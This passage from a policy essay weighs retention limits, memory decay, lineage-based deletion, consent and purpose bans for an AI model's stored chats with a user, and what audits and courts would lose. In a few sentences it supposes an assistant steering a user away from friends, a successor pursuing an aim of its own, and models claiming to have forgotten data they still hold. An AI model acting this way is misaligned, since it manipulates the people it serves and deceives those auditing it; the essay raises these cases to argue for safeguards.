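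A company can easily end a voluntary limit on data retention, as Yahoo did. According to CDT's *Yahoo! Data Retention*, Yahoo had led the industry by keeping identifiable search logs for only 90 days, and no US law directly limited what companies themselves did with such data. Yahoo said it ended the limit because it needed more data to personalise shopping recommendations and news.

The value of old data also depends on the subject. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) compared text from different Reddit forums and found that it lost relevance at different speeds. Where text loses relevance quickly, a steady supply of new data is worth more to a company than a large old collection. Text in general ages slowly as training material. For teaching a model to predict the next word, 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text are about as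 useful as 50 megabytes of current text. But a fact about one person can lose its value in a day. Ana's building schedules are useless once the building is finished, while her sister's name will be useful for decades.

*Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (Miller and Skiera, 2023) estimates how limiting the lifetime of cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a returning browser, would affect their value for advertising. A one-year limit would reduce the total value of all cookies by 9%, and a two-year limit by 5%. The one-year limit would cost European websites about €904 million a year, or €2.08 per internet user. Only 13% of cookies became more valuable per day as they aged, but those were worth about four times the average. The journal version (Miller and Skiera, 2024) draws on about 128 million ad views by 54,127 users.

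Newer work on shopping and payments also finds that the benefit of a longer history levels off. In *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used records from the Chinese payment service Alipay to predict outcomes such as customers' preferences and credit risk. Accuracy improved little beyond about 60 days of raw history, because people's habits repeat. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) reports a similar result for online shopping. Extending the history from 60 days to 360 brought only small gains, which stopped after about two months, while training took at least five times as long. In *MoF* (2026), a system that predicts how people will rate products did best with each person's most recent 128 or so interactions.

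Other systems do better with longer histories. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a personalised model did best with the full history and worse with only 10 to 50 relevant records. The Yandex system also gained from long histories. These conflicting results suggest that the value of old records depends partly on the design of the system that uses them.

It isn't clear whether a more capable successor would get more from the older months of data. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* suggests that making good use of a full year of data would take a substantially larger model. But when Dou and colleagues doubled the size of their model, accuracy hardly changed. Both studies used models far smaller than those behind an assistant, and neither used conversations as input.

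### Alternatives to a time limit

A provider or a legislator could restrict what a successor does with Ana's records in other ways. Each blocks different uses.

| Measure | What a successor could no longer do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit on chats and summaries | Use anything Ana revealed only before the cut-off | Infer her recurring traits, or exploit a current crisis |
| Expiry by category | Read old chats on listed subjects, such as health | Work out the same facts from other chats |
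| Deleting summaries with their sources | Rely on a note after Ana has deleted the chat behind it | Use everything she hasn't deleted |
| Fresh consent for each new model | Read old records before Ana agrees | Use them in any permitted way once she has agreed |
| A store held by the user | Search millions of people's records for someone to pressure | Influence Ana with whatever it receives to answer her |
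| A ban on certain purposes | Lawfully use the records for, say, advertising | Influence Ana while answering her, or serve a thief who ignores the ban |

**Expiry by category** would let a provider delete chats about health after a month and keep those about suppliers for years. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes a more flexible version, which scores each memory by its usefulness, sensitivity and size, and removes the lowest-scoring ones when the store is full. Either version depends on labelling sensitive chats correctly, and the labels would help a thief find those chats. Ordinary chats can also reveal a sensitive fact, as Ana's questions about a one-person lease reveal her separation.

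Some designs let memories fade instead of giving them a fixed deletion date. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) calculates the strength of a memory as e^(−t/S), where t is the number of days since the assistant last used it. S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. If the system deleted memories below a strength of 0.1, an unused one would last 2.3 days, while one the assistant had used nine times would last 23 days after its last use. An assistant that kept bringing up the loan would delay the deletion of that record, even if Ana never mentioned the loan again. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) also covers systems that rank old memories lower without deleting them. These offer little protection against a successor model, which could rank the same memories differently.

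**Deleting summaries with their sources** is hard because a system needs a record of where each note came from. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, current models fail to delete information on request even when they reply that they have forgotten it. The paper proposes a map of which messages depend on which others, so that deleting one also removes those that repeat its content. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) adds encryption, so that destroying the key to the deleted records also makes copies in backups unreadable.

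*Forget the Lineage* also recommends that a model read as little as possible when it writes a note. If it reads five years of chats to write Ana's profile, any of them could have influenced any line, so deleting one chat safely means discarding the whole profile. If it reads one chat at a time, deleting a chat means discarding only a few notes. In experiments with small models, rewriting the notes afterwards took little compute.

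Even after a chat and its summaries are completely deleted, an assistant can sometimes work out a secret from what remains. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations. Some messages stated a secret outright, while ordinary ones revealed it only in combination. In one case, a contract names a firm, a filing names its owner, and a record of a dinner names the owner's spouse. The researchers deleted the outright statement and everything derived from it. Assistants using a system that searched whole conversations still found the secret 17% to 29% of the time. When the same models were given all the surviving clues, they found it at least 97% of the time.

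A successor with better search could therefore recover things that the present assistant seems to have forgotten. Even after a model picked ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable across the systems tested. The researchers planted the clues, so these figures don't show how often real secrets leave such a trail. A time limit helps here because it eventually deletes the contract, the filing and the dinner without anyone having to notice the connection.

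**Fresh consent** would mean asking Ana before each new model uses her old records. But her chat about Marta could have passed through three models in under two years, and people asked that often tend to click "agree". A provider could instead ask only when a new model can infer much more from the same records, which it could test by running the old and new models on volunteers' histories and comparing the results. If Ana refused after the provider had retired the old model, she would need to be able to use the new one without her old records. Her consent also couldn't cover Marta, whose account of events is in the inbox.

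**A store held by the user** would protect best against large-scale misuse. If each person's history stayed on their own phone, nobody could search a billion histories at once, and a company that bought the provider wouldn't receive them. Hayashi and Shin's result makes this more practical, because a small program on the phone could select a few thousand characters and send only those to a large model. The provider would still see what the phone sent and could build a new record from it, so it would have to delete each request after answering. Ana would also need a backup in case she lost her phone.

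Under **a ban on certain purposes**, Ana loses the least, because her assistant keeps its full memory. A ban written into law applies to every later model and owner, whereas a company can rewrite its own promises. Outsiders would struggle to enforce the ban, because they can't tell from an advert which old chat led to it. A ban also doesn't stop a model from using the records for an aim of its own.

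### What audits and courts would lose

Shorter retention would destroy evidence as well as private information. Zaman and Garimella's donors could hand over every chat since they opened their accounts. Under a twelve-month limit, the researchers would have had only the last year of chats and couldn't have tested what a model learns from someone's first messages.

Courts would face the same problem. With a twelve-month limit, nearly all of the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to produce for the New York Times lawsuit would have been deleted before the order, unless the case had already obliged the company to preserve them. Gradual influence would be especially hard to prove. If an assistant began steering Ana away from her friends in early 2028 and she realised it only in 2030, the first conversations would no longer exist. A company could welcome a short limit because it would remove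 evidence against the company.

A provider can keep records for a court without giving a model access to them. It could move old chats into a sealed archive, as OpenAI did with the chats it preserved under the 2025 order. But hackers could still steal such an archive, and a later owner might decide to open it.

A log of access would be less risky because it could show which model read which of Ana's entries, when, and for what purpose, without containing the text. An auditor could use it to check whether an advertising system had used her health chats, or whether a new model had read her records before she agreed. The log couldn't show what the assistant said to her. For that, Ana could keep her own exported copy, which a retention limit on the provider wouldn't affect.
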